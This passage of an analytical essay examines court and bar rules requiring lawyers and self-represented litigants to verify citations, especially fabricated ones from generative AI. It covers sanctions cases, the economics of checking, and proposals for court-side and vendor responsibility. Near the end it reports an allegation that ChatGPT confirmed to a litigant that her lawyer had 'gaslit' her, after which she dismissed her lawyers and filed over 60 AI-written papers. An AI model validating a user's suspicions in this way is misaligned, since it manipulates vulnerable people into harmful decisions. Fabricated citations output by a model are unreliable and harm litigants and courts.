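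The court's opinion is largely about generative AI, but the rule never mentions it. A lawyer breaks the promise by using a bad citation, whether it came from an old brief or a chatbot. Elefant had preferred this kind of rule because lawyers often can't tell which products use generative AI.

Connecticut's state judges took the narrower approach in June 2026. According to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, lawyers and self-represented litigants there must independently verify any citations, legal authorities and evidence they get from generative AI tools. Because the duty extends to evidence, it could cover a model's summary of a party's emails.

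The Tenth Circuit followed in November, becoming the first federal appeals court with such a rule. Its clerk, Chris Wolpert, said the court received only a few comments on the draft. *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, describes the final version in detail. Under the rule, a human must confirm that the authorities exist, that the quotations and citations are accurate, and that the decisions support the arguments. The filer also certifies that the document has no improper purpose and that the record supports its factual statements.

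| | Florida | Connecticut | Tenth Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | May 28, 2026 | June 2026 | November 20, 2026 |
| In force | June 15, 2026 | | January 1, 2027 |
| Who is bound | Every signer, with or without a lawyer | Lawyers and self-represented litigants | Lawyers and self-represented litigants |
| What they must do | Promise that authorities exist and are accurately cited | Independently verify AI-generated citations, authorities and evidence | Certify that a human checked authorities, quotations and support |
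| Possible penalties | Reprimand, contempt, striking the document, dismissal, costs, legal fees or others | Sanctions that can end the case | Loss of the argument, striking the document, dismissing the appeal or affirming the decision below, fines, legal fees, discipline |

Accounts of the Tenth Circuit's rule differ on whether it applies to every filing. InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian article on the September draft, described a duty only for papers prepared with AI, and Henderson also describes the final rule as covering filings that use AI. But РАПСИ describes a human check of documents before filing and adds that the court does not forbid AI, which suggests that the duty applies whether or not AI was used. If the narrower account is right, lawyers face the difficulty Elefant described.

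Several of these penalties fall mainly on the client. If the Tenth Circuit dismisses an appeal because a lawyer never checked the citations, the client loses the case over work they probably never saw. Kassin thought a similar problem had made judges reluctant to strike pleadings before 1983. The Tenth Circuit can fine the lawyer instead, so how much clients suffer will depend on which penalties its judges use.

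### Whether the promise replaces the inquiry

Florida's older promises allow for honest mistakes, because a signer vouches that there are good grounds for the document only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The new promise about authorities has no such qualification. If a lawyer looks up every case but copies one wrong page number from a database, the rule, taken literally, makes that lawyer's representation false. The lawyer's care would matter only when the judge decides whether to impose a sanction, which the rule permits but does not require.

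This is close to strict liability, which holds people responsible for a bad result however careful they were. The stricter rule makes little practical difference for invented cases, because they are so easy to expose that almost anyone who files one has also failed to make a reasonable inquiry.

The difference is larger for the words "accurately cited", which the Florida Supreme Court did not define. If they cover quotations and page numbers, even careful people will sometimes break the promise. If they also mean that each case supports the point it is cited for, lawyers will sometimes break it by reading a decision differently from the judge. Self-represented litigants are most at risk because they make the same promise without legal training. Florida's judges could avoid most of these problems by sanctioning only people who did not check, but they would then be applying a reasonable inquiry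 test again.

Barksdale has proposed nearly the same words for Rule 11, where they would probably have a different effect. The four existing certifications follow a phrase that limits them to what the signer knows and believes after a reasonable inquiry, and the same limit would apply to a fifth item in that list. A signer who checked properly and still got a page number wrong would not violate the rule, but one who never looked up an invented case would, even if the argument it supported was good law. Her proposal would therefore close the gap in Rule 11 without strict liability, as long as the committee added the new words to the list and not in a separate sentence.

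The Tenth Circuit's rule also differs from Florida's because its certificate covers how the work was done as well as the result. Suppose a lawyer uses reliable software to check every citation, reads none of the cases, and files a brief whose citations are all real and accurate. The lawyer has kept the promise Florida requires about authorities but has signed a false certificate in the Tenth Circuit, since no human did the checking. Greenberg and Roth disagreed about much the same thing in *Garr*. Florida's approach is easier to enforce, because a judge can test the citations without asking how the lawyer prepared them.

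### Whether Rule 11 already covers it

Lawyers who opposed the Fifth Circuit's certificate argued that existing rules were enough. According to InternetUA, Wolpert, the Tenth Circuit's clerk, acknowledged to Reuters that lawyers already have to check their papers for accuracy, but said the court keeps receiving AI-generated material that nobody has checked.

People who ignored one duty may also ignore a second one with the same content. A lawyer who habitually signs without reading can sign a certificate that way too, and Hersh was willing to mislead the Fifth Circuit even after it questioned her directly. The problem may also be shrinking without new rules. Henderson reports that Damien Charlotin, who keeps a worldwide database of these cases, found fewer of them in 2026 and attributes the decline to greater awareness and better models.

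The objection is weaker for the Tenth Circuit, however, because Rule 11 governs federal trial courts, not appeals. When an appeals court finds a fabricated case, it has to borrow Rule 11's reasoning, as the Second Circuit did in *Park*, or rely on a general disciplinary power. The new rule gives the Tenth Circuit its own version of most of Rule 11's requirements. Self-represented litigants, few of whom will have read *Park*, can also learn from it what they have to check.

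Amending Rule 11 itself would duplicate more of what courts already require. Judges who follow *Park* make signers read their authorities, so Barksdale's amendment would mainly confirm their practice. It would change results before judges who follow *Golden Eagle* and ask only whether the argument as a whole is frivolous. It might also save lawyers some trouble. Barksdale's own court, the Middle District of Florida, began requiring AI certificates in May 2026, and she hopes a national rule would make such orders unnecessary, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Urges Nationwide Rule to Curb Fake AI-generated Case Citations* (2026).

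The federal committee on civil rules listed her request as pending and was due to consider it that October. PolicyRisk's *Court Rules Overhaul* dates the meeting October 21. The amendments the judiciary had published for comment in August did not include one to Civil Rule 11. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana's *Proposed Rules Amendments Published for Public Comment Until Feb. 15, 2027* (2026) lists changes to Civil Rules 5, 5.2, 6 and 55, and the "Rule 11" it lists is a criminal rule.

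Even with the committee's support, the change would be slow. A proposal normally goes out for six months of public comment, then needs approval from the Judicial Conference, the judiciary's policymaking body, and from the Supreme Court. Congress then has time to block it. On the usual timetable, an amendment published in August 2027 would take effect in December 2029 at the earliest.

The judiciary's wider effort to write AI rules is not going well either. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* says officials are "inching toward mothballing" their most prominent project, amid worries about the burden on litigators and disagreement over how to define AI. Barksdale's amendment would not need a definition of AI, because her wording, like Florida's, does not mention it.

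## The view that checking should vary with the tool, the task and the stakes

A rule that a human must check every authority requires the same check for a familiar standard that a lawyer has cited for years and a surprising decision that a chatbot has just suggested. Some lawyers would rather put the effort where errors are likely or would do the most harm. They can cite Rule 11, which requires an inquiry reasonable "under the circumstances". The tool that produced a claim is arguably one of those circumstances, much as reliance on a client or another lawyer was in the 1983 committee note.

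### The American Bar Association's opinion

The best-known version of this view is Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024 by the ethics committee of the American Bar Association (ABA), the main national lawyers' organization. It interprets the ABA's model rules of professional conduct, so judges applying Rule 11 don't have to follow it. Under the opinion, the necessary degree of review depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may need to verify less when using a tool designed for legal practice, or when using a tool for a discrete task such as generating ideas, especially if earlier experience with the tool gives "a reasonable basis for relying on its results".

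The committee's example was a lawyer who has to summarize many long contracts. If the lawyer first tests the tool on a smaller set and finds the summaries accurate, they may not need to review the whole set by hand.

The committee also said that lawyers remain fully responsible for their work whatever level of review they choose, and may not leave a model to advise clients or negotiate claims alone. Before filing anything in court, they must review the generated analysis and citations and correct any errors.

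Mississippi's bar copied the ABA's passage about reduced verification into its Ethics Opinion 267 and advised lawyers to "trust but verify". The National Law Review's *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) criticizes both bodies. It describes a hypothetical lawyer who has used a legal research product for some time and never seen it invent a case. The ABA's wording gives that lawyer a reason to check less, and the lawyer may then file a fake citation. Past experience is also a poor guide when companies keep changing their models and safeguards, and the ABA committee called the technology "a rapidly moving target".

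The research example is a little unfair to the ABA, given what its committee wrote about court filings. The article's criticism of the contracts example is stronger, because the committee did not mention how much depended on the contracts, whether the test set resembled the rest, or whether the software might change between the test and the real review. Still, the article accepts the basic idea that checking should vary, since it concludes that lawyers should verify "according to risk".

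The example also leaves out how many contracts to test. Suppose a lawyer picks 50 at random and finds no mistakes in the summaries. The tool could still be getting nearly 6% of summaries wrong, since at that rate a sample of 50 would contain no mistakes about one time in twenty. To rule out a 1% error rate with the same confidence, the lawyer would need about 300 error-free summaries, and to rule out 0.1%, about 3,000. If there were only 500 contracts, about 225 error-free summaries would be enough to rule out the 1% rate, but checking them would take nearly half the reading the tool was supposed to save.

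### What a check is worth

The ABA committee did not explain how to weigh the burden of checking against the risk. Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit suggested a way to do this for accidents in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand reasoned that a precaution is required when its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. He concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

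Hand's test comes from negligence law, but the Seventh Circuit's standard in *Lebovitz* is close to it. The *Lebovitz* standard differs in leaving out the size of the harm.

Suppose a brief has 40 citations, and checking each one takes six minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour, or $30. Checking all of them takes four hours and costs $1,200. If each citation has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%.

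| | Error rate of 1% | Error rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false citation in the brief | About 33% | About 4% |
| A $30 check pays if an error costs more than | $3,000 | $30,000 |

The second row assumes that each false citation does separate damage. If most of the damage comes from the first one, because a single fake is enough to discredit a brief, it makes more sense to compare the $1,200 with the cost of filing a bad brief. Checking everything is then worthwhile if a bad brief would cost more than about $3,600 at the higher error rate, or about $30,600 at the lower one. The firms in *Lacey* had to pay their opponent roughly the second amount, though most fines in these cases have been far smaller.

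At a 4% risk per brief, a lawyer who files one such brief a month would file a false citation about once every two years.

Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that the more work a model does for lawyers, the more they have to verify by hand, so the net value is often negligible. In the example, the model saves a lawyer ten hours of drafting, six of which remain after the checks. If the lawyer also had to spend half an hour reading each decision, the reading would take 20 hours and more than cancel the saving. But a lawyer who researched the brief without a model would have had to read the decisions too, so it is misleading to attribute all 20 hours to using AI. The only check that was rarely needed before is confirming that a case exists.

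### Why a sample misses rare errors

A lawyer who can't justify checking all 40 citations might check ten at random. If two of the 40 are false, the chance of missing both is (30/40) × (29/39), or about 56%. The lawyer would have to check 27 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one, and might still miss the other.

Sampling is good at detecting a batch that is mostly bad, like the accusations in *Business Guides*. It's much less useful for a brief in which one fake case among dozens of real ones can lead to a sanction.

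If a sample turns up a fake, the lawyer can no longer assume that errors are rare. *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* (Rovini, 2026) describes a New York foreclosure case, *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, in which the defendant's opening brief on appeal cited six nonexistent cases. The bank pointed this out and asked for sanctions. By the end of the appeal, the defendant's side had cited at least 23 fabricated cases in total across five filings, more than half of them after it was on notice. The court fined the defendant's lawyer $5,000 for the fabrications and another $2,500 for pursuing a frivolous appeal. Even someone who generally favors light checking should agree that the lawyer owed a full check after the first complaint, just as Finley Kumble did once three of its client's ten accusations had collapsed.

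The figures above also assume that errors are independent, but errors may come in clusters. If one brief in 20 has eight false citations among its 40 and the other 19 have none, the average error rate is still 1%, but only 5% of briefs contain a false citation, compared with 33% before. Ten random checks in the affected brief would catch at least one of the eight about 92% of the time. Clustering therefore helps a lawyer who samples at random, but a lawyer who checks only the first few pages could miss the whole cluster.

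*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this second lawyer is in real danger. The researchers built a very simple mathematical model of text generation and gave it a prompt based on *Mata*, mixing undisputed facts with the unsettled question of whether a bankruptcy pauses the time limit. The model repeated some facts and produced six pieces of sound legal analysis before the unsettled question caused it to switch to a fabricated case. By then, a lawyer reading along would have had good reason to trust the output.

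This evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers represented the whole system by a single attention head, one of the many components a language model uses to weigh earlier text, and they chose the numerical values for facts, sound analysis and fabrication themselves. Their result shows that such a switch can happen in principle, but not how often commercial products behave this way. It is consistent with *Mata*, where ChatGPT invented cases on a point that had little real authority. A lawyer who checks only a sample of citations should draw it from all parts of the brief and also check every authority on an unsettled point. Restrepo and his colleagues would have lawyers verify every citation.

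### Five checks at different prices

The $30 figure is a single cost for checking a citation, but checking involves several jobs, some much cheaper than others. The times below are rough estimates.

| What the signer confirms | How | Time | When the signer owes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Look up the citation in a legal database | About a minute | Always |
| The quotation matches | Search the source for the words | A minute or two | Always |
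| The source is still good law | Use a citator, a service that lists later decisions about a case | A few minutes, or longer if later courts have criticized it | Always |
| The source supports the claim | Read the relevant passage and its context | From a few minutes to an hour | Always for the passage; further reading depends on the stakes |
| The facts from the record are right | Open the cited page, or search the file if no single page would show it | From a minute to several days | Always for a cited page; broader searches depend on the stakes |

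At $300 an hour, a lawyer's one-minute lookup costs $5. If one citation in a thousand is false, the lookup is worthwhile whenever a false citation would do more than $5,000 of damage. At a 1% error rate, that threshold falls to $500. Confirming quotations costs little more, so a lawyer would save almost nothing by stopping to decide which citations to check.

But these quick checks miss many errors. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, list eight ways a generated legal answer can fail, and a nonexistent source is only one of them. In their main example, someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether there are 30 days to appeal. A model answers yes and cites a federal rule that sets a 30-day limit, but the next part of the same rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The rule exists and is in force, and the model could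 quote it perfectly, yet a client who asked on day 40 might give up an appeal that was still open.

Only the fourth check, on whether the source supports the claim, would catch that mistake. Lawyers would also most like to cut back this check, because it takes the longest. Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest examining the statements that are consequential, meaning that the user would plausibly act differently depending on whether the statement is true, for example about a deadline or a choice of court. For tools that lawyers use, they ask whether the statement would need authority in a brief or memorandum. Nearly everything with a citation in a brief would need authority, so the stakes can affect how far a lawyer reads beyond the cited passage but will rarely justify skipping the passage itself.

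### Fixed duties for citations and flexible ones for the rest

Several bar bodies make a similar division. The Alaska Bar Association's *Ethics Opinion 2025-1* (2025) makes the scope of review depend on "the tool used and the task performed", but requires lawyers to verify that every citation accurately reflects its source.

California's bar came to this view after proposing a stricter rule. Its first draft, in March 2026, would have required lawyers to independently review and verify "any output" they used in representing a client, according to the ABA Journal's *California bar proposes first AI-specific changes to ethics rules*. The Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* argues that lawyers using agents, tools that carry out many steps with little supervision, could hardly comply without losing the time the agents save. The Daily Journal's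 *How California's strict AI rules threaten access to justice for public defenders* warns that the burden would fall on people with little money for lawyers.

The revised draft in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls for lawyers to exercise professional judgment over all aspects of their use of technology, which leaves room for different amounts of checking. But it keeps a fixed duty to make sure, before citing a legal authority to a court, that the authority is not "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context".

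The most detailed case for calibration is a comment on that draft by a Los Angeles lawyer, Morris (2026), in *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*. He thinks "all aspects" could be read as a duty to reconstruct hidden computations that no lawyer can inspect. He also rejects two slogans he had heard from other lawyers, "verify every word" and "review only the final output". His proposed text would make review depend on:

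- how material the task is
- how much the tool can do and access without supervision
- whether the information is reliable and can be traced to a source
- whether anyone outside will receive, rely on or act on the result
- the foreseeable consequences of an error

This view adds a factor missing from the appeals courts' lists, the harm a false claim could do. Morris thinks a lawyer should spend little time checking a formatting change and a great deal checking a message that an AI agent is about to send to the other side. He did not propose changing the fixed duty to verify citations.

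California has also put the division into a statute. Senate Bill 574 requires lawyers to take "reasonable steps" to verify all AI-generated material, according to Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?*. It also requires a lawyer to have personally read and verified each citation in court papers. That language follows a 2025 California appeal, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which a lawyer who relied on fabricated quotations had to pay $10,000. An analysis for the California Legislature notes that the court applied the duty to citations from "generative AI or any other source". Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to TypeLaw's *What California SB 574 Means for Attorneys Drafting Briefs with GenAI* (2026).

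A late change to SB 574 may matter to lawyers who co-sign a filing. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026) shows that legislators replaced "the attorney responsible" for the filing with "an attorney responsible". One lawyer's reading might therefore be enough for a whole team. The judges in *Wadsworth* and *Lexos* did not have to decide whether it would be.

A 2025 Texas ethics opinion, as quoted by Internet For Lawyers, tells lawyers to "always verify the accuracy of any responses" from a generative tool, which leaves no room for judgment about when to check. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on October 31, place verification under the duty of diligence and define "consequential use" separately, which suggests more concern with the stakes.

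For a brief full of citations, the calibrated view with these fixed duties differs little from the existing rule in *Park v. Kim* that lawyers must read what they cite. The two differ more over work without citations, such as summarizing contracts, sorting emails or trying out arguments.

### Error rates that nobody knows

Hand's test requires a probability, and lawyers rarely have one. In the example, lowering the probability from 1% to 0.1% made the break-even loss ten times larger, so a lawyer who assumes 0.1% when the true rate is 1% could skip checks that were worth doing. The ABA committee's opinion cites a Stanford study in which legal research products hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, far above either figure. A new release can also make an old measurement useless. No small firm will run 3,000 tests to establish a 0.1% error rate, and the product would probably change before it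 finished.

The best reply is that the lawyer often doesn't need to know the tool's error rate, because looking up a citation for $5 is worthwhile at almost any plausible rate. The rate matters for expensive checks, such as reading thousands of contracts or emails. There a lawyer can assume that an untested tool is unreliable, and check less only after a recent test on the same kind of document with the same version of the software. This will reduce the savings from AI on the large projects where lawyers hope to save the most, but that follows from not knowing how well the tool works.

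### Harm to other people

A false citation makes the opponent spend hours searching. The client may lose an appeal over it, and a judge may believe it, as the Georgia trial court did in *Shahid*. Hand's test includes all of these losses, whoever bears them. But the signer decides how much to check, and may think mainly about a possible fine. A level of checking that seems reasonable to the signer may therefore be too low once everyone's losses are counted. If a court received 500 briefs a year like the one in the example, about 20 would contain a false citation even at the 0.1% error rate.

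Defenders can answer that the judge, not the signer, applies the standard and can count everyone's losses. That works if signers expect judges to count them. But counting them is hard, because nobody has a good estimate of how much harm a false citation does to a court that relies on it. A fixed duty to run the cheap checks avoids the problem for citations, since no signer can then decide that the checks aren't worth $5.

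Applying Hand's test also requires deciding whose burden to count when checking is harder for some lawyers than others. A solo practitioner without a subscription to a commercial database may need longer to check each citation, and taken literally the test would let that lawyer check less. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) recognizes that firms have different resources but applies the same obligations to all of them. This seems right for court papers, because the opponent suffers the same harm whatever the size of the firm that filed them.

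Some lawyers will object to weighing the burden of checking against the expected harm. A lawyer who cites a case is telling a judge what it decided, whereas a barge owner who leaves a barge unattended has not told anyone that it is safe. On this view the lawyer should know that the statement is true before making it, even when the burden is greater than the expected harm. Rule 11 does not go quite that far, since the signer certifies only a belief formed after reasonable inquiry. But the objection helps explain why even advocates of calibration, such as Morris, accept fixed duties for citations.

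### Excuses after the fact

A flexible standard gives a sympathetic judge many reasons to forgive a lawyer, such as a year of using the tool without trouble, a close deadline or the minor importance of the point. Any of these might have been a sensible reason to check less at the time, but a lawyer can also come up with them after getting caught. Kassin found in 1985 that judges often excused lawyers who had meant well, even though the standard was objective and sanctions were mandatory. Appeals courts are unlikely to correct such leniency, because they defer to trial judges on Rule 11.

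Hindsight can also work against a careful lawyer. Once a judge knows that a citation was fake, the risk looks more obvious than it did before filing.

One remedy for both problems is a record made at the time. Rovini recommends that firms retrieve every cited case, compare the quotations and the record, and have a supervisor sign off in writing. Morris thinks consequential uses of AI should be auditable but opposes requiring lawyers to keep every prompt. A dated list of the citations, with a note of who checked what, would take a few minutes and would show a judge what the signer had decided before anything went wrong. Without one, the judge has to decide whether to believe the signer's account, as the Fifth Circuit did when Hersh described how she had prepared the brief in *Fletcher*.

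## The view that part of the burden belongs to courts and tool makers

Schwartz, Avianca's lawyers and Castel each searched for *Varghese*, and none of them found it. In principle, software could have run the same search once, either before ChatGPT displayed the citation or when the brief reached the court. Some people would therefore shift part of the checking from the signer to courts and tool makers. Their argument is strongest for self-represented litigants, who have to research the law without training and usually without a paid legal database.

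### How many people this affects

On October 12, 2026, Charlotin's database listed 1,492 US decisions about hallucinated material. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 885 (59%) that involved self-represented litigants and 587 that involved lawyers. These figures are not error rates. Charlotin warns in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not track all fake citations, and nobody knows how many went unnoticed.

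More people are also suing without a lawyer. Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) found that the self-represented share of federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' suits, had stayed near 11% for two decades but reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports about 23,000 self-represented suits a year before 2023 and 41,490 in 2025. The growth came in areas such as consumer credit, where the main task is to tell a clear factual story, and hardly at all in patent or securities cases. Shah and Levy do not claim to have shown that chatbots caused the growth, because everyone got access at once and there is no comparison group.

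Most civil suits are in state courts, where the evidence is thinner. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a study that used filings from Charlotin's database as known examples of AI drafting. The researchers estimated what share of newer complaints resembled those filings more than they resembled complaints written before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara County, California, that share rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. But one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints under different settings, so the estimate depends heavily on the researchers' calibration.

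A generated complaint may contain no false citations. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that AI detectors disproportionately flag the writing of people whose first language is not English. A court that used a detector to choose whose papers to examine would burden those people unfairly. Looking up everyone's citations would avoid the problem.

### *Moore v. City of Del City*

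Rashonna Moore sued her employer, an Oklahoma city, for race and age discrimination. The trial judge dismissed her federal claims because she had not complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission within 300 days. Moore appealed without a lawyer and argued that she had filed her lawsuit on time. She had, but the judge had ruled on the deadline for complaining to the commission. Three Tenth Circuit judges held in *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025) that she had given up her challenge by not addressing that ruling.

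Her brief cited eleven cases that the judges could not find and two real ones that did not appear to support her points. The judges ordered her to supply copies of the eleven or explain where they came from, and to identify any AI tools, prompts and outputs she had used. She answered more than two weeks late and neither admitted nor denied using AI. She blamed differences in how printed reports and databases number cases, citing *Cohen v. United States* in support. That case does not exist either, and its citation leads to the middle of an unrelated civil rights decision.

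The judges said the "principal misuse" of AI was her failure to verify that the cases existed, and a "lesser misuse" was her failure to confirm that the two real cases supported her. They saw nothing inherently wrong with using AI, and said inventing the cases herself would have been worse.

The judges affirmed the trial judge's decision and, in the alternative, dismissed Moore's appeal as a sanction. In any future filing in that court, she must state under penalty of perjury whether she used generative AI and verify that every cited case exists. The judges did not fine her, but they warned that other litigants, with or without lawyers, could lose an appeal outright or have to pay the opponent's fees. The order is not binding precedent, but the Tenth Circuit's 2027 rule will require a similar certificate from other litigants.

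The dismissal did not change the result, because Moore had already lost on other grounds. Checking her citations would not have saved the appeal either. She was arguing about the wrong deadline and needed someone to tell her so.

Fines for self-represented litigants seem unusual. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, published in March 2026, found at least 24 in Charlotin's database since mid-2023.

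### What a litigant can check for free

The nonprofit Free Law Project runs CourtListener, a free database where anyone can enter a citation and see whether it leads to a case. Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that this tool looks up one citation at a time and does not show whether the case supports the point it is cited for. Developers can check a whole brief at once through a separate service. The project is still building a free citator, so finding out whether a later court has overturned a case may require a paid subscription.

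Someone without a lawyer can therefore confirm that a case exists, open it and search for a quotation. Judging whether its reasoning applies to their situation is much harder. Under *Thomas* and *Business Guides*, judges can already expect less legal research from someone who is not a lawyer. Combined with the distinction in *Moore*, these decisions would support a standard that strictly requires self-represented litigants to confirm that cases exist but is more forgiving when they misinterpret them.

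Even that might close off help people could not otherwise afford. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026) cites an index that ranks the United States 112th of 143 countries for accessible and affordable civil justice. Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, has seen both "better pleadings" and hallucinations from self-represented litigants. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, calls it a "scandal" that cheap AI tools have "betrayed" so many of them.

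This is a good argument against banning AI, as some courts have done, and against dismissing a case that might have had merit. It is a much weaker argument against a duty to look up citations, since someone could check ten of them in about ten minutes. People have to know that the check is necessary, but a court can tell them on its filing forms.

It is also unclear how much AI helps people who represent themselves. According to the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*, self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of their federal cases from 1998 to 2017. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that some research finds AI has had little effect on outcomes, while other data suggest that courts dismiss AI-drafted suits earlier and more often.

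### Whether admitting a mistake should lower the penalty

Oscar Brownfield, a substitute teacher and wrestling coach in Oklahoma, sued his school district. He says it removed him illegally after he complained about discrimination against female athletes. He represented himself and asked the court to sanction the district's lawyers. They replied that eight of the cases in his motion either did not exist, did not contain the words he quoted or did not hold what he said they did.

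Brownfield admitted that he had used AI and not checked its citations. Before the hearing, he completed a two-month, $1,800 AI course that covered hallucinations, and he promised not to use generative AI in that court again. Berman's *Well-Reasoned “Hallucination” Analysis* quotes the March 2026 ruling at length. The magistrate judge applied the objective standard and found that Brownfield had not made a reasonable inquiry.

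The district's lawyers had asked for $7,000. The judge chose $500, about the cost of two hours of one lawyer's time, as the least severe sanction that would adequately punish and deter. The judge gave Brownfield credit for his candor, the course and his promise, and took into account that he had no lawyer. Brownfield then asked a district judge to cancel the sanction, arguing that precedent entitles self-represented litigants to more leniency, but he lost, Bloomberg Government reports.

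Lawyers can also reduce a penalty by admitting a mistake, and several have made theirs worse by not doing so. Vaquill describes *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), in which the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. The judges wrote that lesser sanctions might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed their AI use and apologized when they moved to correct the errors. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon federal court found that lawyers had deleted fake cases but left in the accompanying statements of law, and called this a cover-up. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who corrected invented quotations only by removing the quotation marks. The court fined him $2,500 but spared his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees.

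The objection to leniency is that people have less reason to check if they expect an apology to reduce their penalty. They still have a reason if they expect to be caught and the reduced penalty is worse than the work of checking. Brownfield's fine and course cost him $2,300, while looking up and reading eight cases would have taken a day at most.

The timing of the admission matters too. By the time Brownfield admitted his mistake, the district's lawyers had spent hours on his citations. A litigant who finds a fake and reports it before anyone else checks the citations saves the opponent that work, so a court could reasonably waive the entire penalty. After the opponent has found the fake, a full waiver would have the same weakness as the safe harbor, because a careless filer could apologize and do it again.

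Credit for remedial steps can also be unfair. Many self-represented litigants could not afford an $1,800 course. A judge who wants to reward effort could give the same credit for a corrected brief with a note on how the litigant checked each citation.

### Checks when a paper is filed

Princeton researchers Liu, Stammbach and Henderson have considered handing some of the work of checking citations to the courts. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, they identified more than 1,000 filings with hallucinated citations. The basic technology for detecting invented cases already exists. Free Law Project's service for developers compares a brief's citations with more than 18 million in CourtListener and flags those it cannot find.

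Courts also have experience with automated screening. The National Center for State Courts' *Improving document processing with automation* describes software that Texas courts use because clerks could not keep up with the volume of electronic filings. It confirms that filings meet minimum standards, which do not include the accuracy of citations. eCourtDate's *AI Filing Detection Software* advertises a product for courts that does check citations and sends anything suspicious to a person instead of rejecting the filing. But no court appears to have published results from running such checks on all its filings, so nobody yet knows how many fakes they catch or how much staff time they save.

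A court would have to decide what to do when the system flags a citation. Automatic rejection would be risky because the database might lack a genuine but obscure decision, and the litigant could then miss a deadline. A safer approach would be to accept the paper and send the filer a list of the citations the system could not find, with a few days to supply copies or withdraw them. Moore would have learned of the problem with her eleven cases before the judges or the city's lawyers spent time on them. A lazy filer could delete whatever the system flagged and leave the rest unread, but the opponent would still waste less time than now.

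An article in the National Law Review proposes the simpler measure of requiring every citation to link to a reputable database or official source. The filer would notice an invented case when trying to link to it, and the judge's staff could open each real one with a click. But if the rule allowed links to subscription databases, an opponent without a subscription could not open those sources.

### What tool makers owe

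Someone who suffers a loss can sue a company for negligence only if the company owed them a duty of care. In 2023 Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, considered whether companies owe such a duty for what their AI products write. According to James, she proposed in *Negligent AI Speech* that courts start by presuming AI output should be treated like Google search results or mass media products. This would protect AI companies in most cases, since courts have rarely made publishers pay for careless errors in what they print.

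Courts may turn out to be less protective. In May 2025 a federal judge in Orlando let almost all the claims proceed in a suit over the suicide of a teenager who had become obsessed with a Character.AI chatbot. Bambauer called the opinion important in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*. But the ruling came early in the case, and a duty to protect a vulnerable child might not include a duty to get citations right.

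In *Inevitable Errors*, Lidsky and Daves propose a compromise for defamation. AI companies would have to warn users about hallucinations and keep search records for a limited time. If they did, the law would treat them as distributors of information, and users who negligently spread a falsehood would still be responsible for it.

The same compromise would suit court papers. Warnings would help self-represented litigants most, and records could show which product had made an error. The product is often unknown now. Vaquill found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers.

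Companies that sell research products to lawyers bear more responsibility if they promise accuracy. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, observes that these tools have proved "more fallible than they purport to be". But judges still hold the lawyers responsible, as in *Flowz Digital*. In the Sixth Circuit's *Farris* (2026), which Vaquill also describes, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the court said that the risk of error remains even with tools from trusted companies. Keller (2025), in *Judge Warns Fake AI Cites May Need 'Eye-Catching Sanction'*, reports that when a Connecticut lawyer told a judge he had "trusted a tool", the judge held off punishing him but said the courts were growing wary.

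A lawyer misled by a company's promise of "hallucination-free" research might still be able to sue it for breach of contract or false advertising. Winning would recover some of the lawyer's money but would not change the lawyer's duty to the court.

Nippon Life, an insurer, is trying to make OpenAI pay for a self-represented litigant's filings. *Nippon v. Open AI Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of practicing law without a license, interfering with a contract and abuse of process. The litigant, Graciela Dela Torre, had settled a disability claim with Nippon Life in January 2024. About a year later, according to Nippon Life, she asked ChatGPT whether her lawyer had "gaslit" her, and its answer was yes. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings, one of which included an invented citation.

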